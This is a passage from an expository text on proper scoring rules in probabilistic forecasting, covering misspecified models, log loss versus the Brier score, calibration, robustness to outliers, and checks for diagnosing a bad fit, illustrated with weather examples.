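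Which of these fits is better depends on the use. The uniqueness theorem does not rank them, because it concerns only losses whose minimum is the truth. Here the log-loss fit is better for estimating the chance of rain, and the Brier fit is better for the chance of a dry day. Hu and Kash (2025), in *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions*, study this choice for losses that add up weighted penalties for several features of a distribution, such as its mean and its mean square. The weights do not matter if the model contains the truth. Otherwise, in their simulations, the best estimate of a target such as the variance often comes from giving one of the features zero weight.

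### Probabilities given what the forecaster knows

Most forecasts use inputs. Suppose a barometer reads high on half of all days and low on the rest, and the two distributions from the concavity example apply, $(0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$ when it reads high and $(0.2, 0.5, 0.3)$ when it reads low. A forecaster with the barometer can make a separate report for each reading. Her expected loss is then the sum of one term for each reading, and each term is smallest when she reports the probabilities given that reading.

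A forecaster without the barometer minimizes her expected log loss by reporting the average, $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$, every day. She is *calibrated*, meaning that outcomes happen as often as her forecasts imply. Her expected log loss is 1.030, against 0.834 for the forecaster with the barometer. Both report true probabilities, but these differ because "the true probability of snow" depends on the available information.

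*The role of the information set for forecasting* (Holzmann and Eulert, 2014) proves that, for every strictly proper loss, the distribution of the outcome given the available information is the only best forecast, and extra information lowers the expected loss unless it leaves that distribution unchanged.

Waghmare and Ziegel describe a decomposition that separates calibration from information. The expected loss is the uncertainty of the outcome, minus a term for how much the forecasts distinguish between days, plus a term for miscalibration. Suppose a third forecaster has the barometer but exaggerates, reporting $(0.9, 0.05, 0.05)$ on high days and $(0.1, 0.6, 0.3)$ on low ones.

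| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Information used | Miscalibration | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No barometer | 1.030 | 0 | 0 | 1.030 |
| Barometer, honest | 1.030 | 0.195 | 0 | 0.834 |
| Barometer, exaggerated | 1.030 | 0.195 | 0.046 | 0.880 |

The exaggerating forecaster does better than the calibrated one without a barometer, because her information is worth more than her errors cost.

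Such rankings can differ between proper losses. Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, proves that all proper losses rank two forecasters the same way if both use correct models, neither has any estimation error, and one knows everything the other knows. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking may depend on the loss.

When the input is a number recorded to many decimal places, such as air pressure, the same reading may never recur. Observed frequencies would then assign 100% to whatever happened each day, so people use restricted formulas. *Logistic regression*, for example, sets the chance of a yes-or-no event to $F(a + bx)$, where $F(s) = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$. Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger (2015), in *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification*, fitted the formula $F(\theta x)$ to a million simulated observations whose true probabilities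 were $F(-0.5x + 0.2x^3)$, with $x$ spread evenly from −1 to 4. Log loss gave $\theta = 0.60$ and the Brier score gave $\theta = 0.51$. At $x = 2$ the fits predict 77% and 74%, but the true probability is 65%. For some decision thresholds, replacing log loss with another proper loss changed the decision in about 15% of cases.

A restricted formula can also spoil calibration. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) quote the claim in the user guide of scikit-learn, a popular software library, that logistic regression is well calibrated by default because it minimises log loss, and they give a counterexample. The event's true chance is 0 when $x$ is between −3 and −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 between 1 and 3. The logistic curve with the lowest log loss rises smoothly instead of in steps, and just below $x = 1$ it predicts about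 81% where the true chance is 50%. A constant forecast of 50% would be calibrated, but its log loss is 0.693 and the curve's is 0.424, so minimising log loss selects the miscalibrated curve. The true probabilities have a loss of 0.347, but the formula cannot produce them.

### Efficiency and robustness

If the model does contain the truth, then under mild conditions every strictly proper loss leads to it as the record grows, and the losses differ only in sampling error. Maximum likelihood has the smallest error in large samples. For a model with one parameter, *Minimum scoring rule inference* gives the variance of the estimate as

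$$\frac{J}{n K^2},$$

where $J$ is the average squared slope of the loss at the best parameter value and $K$ is now its average curvature there. For log loss with a correct model, $J = K$ and the variance is $1/(nJ)$.

Suppose the weather follows the binomial model with $\theta = 0.35$. After 1,000 days, the estimate of $\theta$ has a standard error of 0.0107 under log loss and 0.0118 under the Brier score. Reaching 0.0107 with the Brier score would take about 1,230 days of data.

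Log loss no longer has this advantage when some of the data are wrong. Suppose a forecaster fits the mean $m$ of a normal density with a standard deviation of one degree to ten temperature readings. All ten should be 15, but a clerk has typed one as 150. Under log loss, an observation $x$ influences the estimate in proportion to $x - m$, so the fitted mean is the ordinary average, 28.5. Under the Brier score's counterpart for densities, the influence is proportional to $(x - m)\,q(x)$. It is strongest one degree from the mean and almost zero beyond five degrees, so the estimate can stay near 15. On clean data, however, the forecaster needs about 54% more observations with this score to estimate the mean as precisely as with log loss.

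*Minimum scoring rule inference* tests how contamination affects 95% confidence regions for a normal mean and standard deviation. With 30 clean observations, the likelihood-based regions contained the true values 94.2% of the time. When 5% of the observations came from a distribution ten times as wide, this coverage fell to 35.7%. It was higher with 10 observations, at 65.2%, because a larger sample makes the region narrower around the wrong values. With the Brier counterpart and a suitable correction, the regions contained the values for the uncontaminated distribution 93.9% of the time at 30 observations.

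Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2018), in *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria*, argue that when every available model is wrong, choosing the divergence is a subjective part of the analysis. They object to using the Kullback-Leibler divergence by default because it gives great weight to the tails of the distribution and can fit the middle poorly. *Robust Bayesian Predictive Model Selection using Bregman Divergence* (2026) also recommends choosing a loss to suit the problem. But a robust loss reduces the influence of outliers whether they are typing errors or real extremes. A forecaster who fits river levels with such a loss may discount the one flood in her record, so she needs some reason to think her outliers are errors.

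### Finding the cause of a bad fit

With real data, $p$ is unknown, so we can't tell whether a forecast has reached the minimum expected loss, as *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) points out. An average log loss of 1.05 may come from a good forecast of unpredictable weather or a poor forecast of predictable weather. We need comparisons to find the cause of a bad fit.

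We can check the loss first, without any data. We choose three unequal probabilities as the truth, compute the exact expected loss, and minimise it over all possible reports. If the minimum is not at the true probabilities, the loss or the program is wrong, and neither more data nor a better model will fix it. The loss $(1 - q_i)^2$, for example, fails this test.

The next check is to fit the model to data simulated from it. With 1,000 simulated days at $\theta = 0.35$, the log-loss estimate should usually fall within 0.02 of that value. If it does, the fitting procedure works, and a poor fit to real data comes from the model or the length of the record.

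A longer record distinguishes between these two causes. In the weather example, the typical excess log loss is:

| Days in the record | Observed frequencies | Binomial model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.064 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.058 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.057 |

Someone who doesn't know the true probabilities can compare the loss on the days used for fitting with the loss on new days. A large gap suggests too little data. If the gap is small but a more flexible model does better on new days, the first model was too restricted. A more flexible model can also do worse because there is too little data to fit it. In one of Patton's simulations, the correct model used the last five values of a series, with parameters estimated from 100 observations. It had a larger squared error than a forecast that repeated the last value.

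Another way to test a model is to fit it with two proper losses. According to *Optimal probabilistic forecasts* (2020), forecasts from a correct model perform equally well whichever proper loss was used to fit them, apart from sampling variation. After 1,000 days of the example's weather, the binomial estimates would be near 0.35 for log loss and 0.28 for the Brier score, with standard errors of 0.012 and 0.014. That gap is too large to be chance, so the model must be wrong. Matching estimates are weaker evidence that a model is right, because a wrong model can also produce them. When Elliott and colleagues spread $x$ evenly from −2.5 to 2.5 instead, the same wrong formula gave $\theta = 0.22$ under both losses, because the errors on the two sides balanced.

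For yes-or-no forecasts with inputs, we can also group the days by forecast and replace each forecast with the frequency observed in its group. Błasiok and colleagues prove that, for any strictly proper loss, a forecaster is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such relabelling lowers her expected loss. In their logistic example, relabelling lowers the log loss from 0.424 to 0.347. This calibration test should use new days, because relabelling always looks helpful on the days that supplied the frequencies. A forecaster who lacks a barometer can still pass the test, and only a new input would lower her loss.
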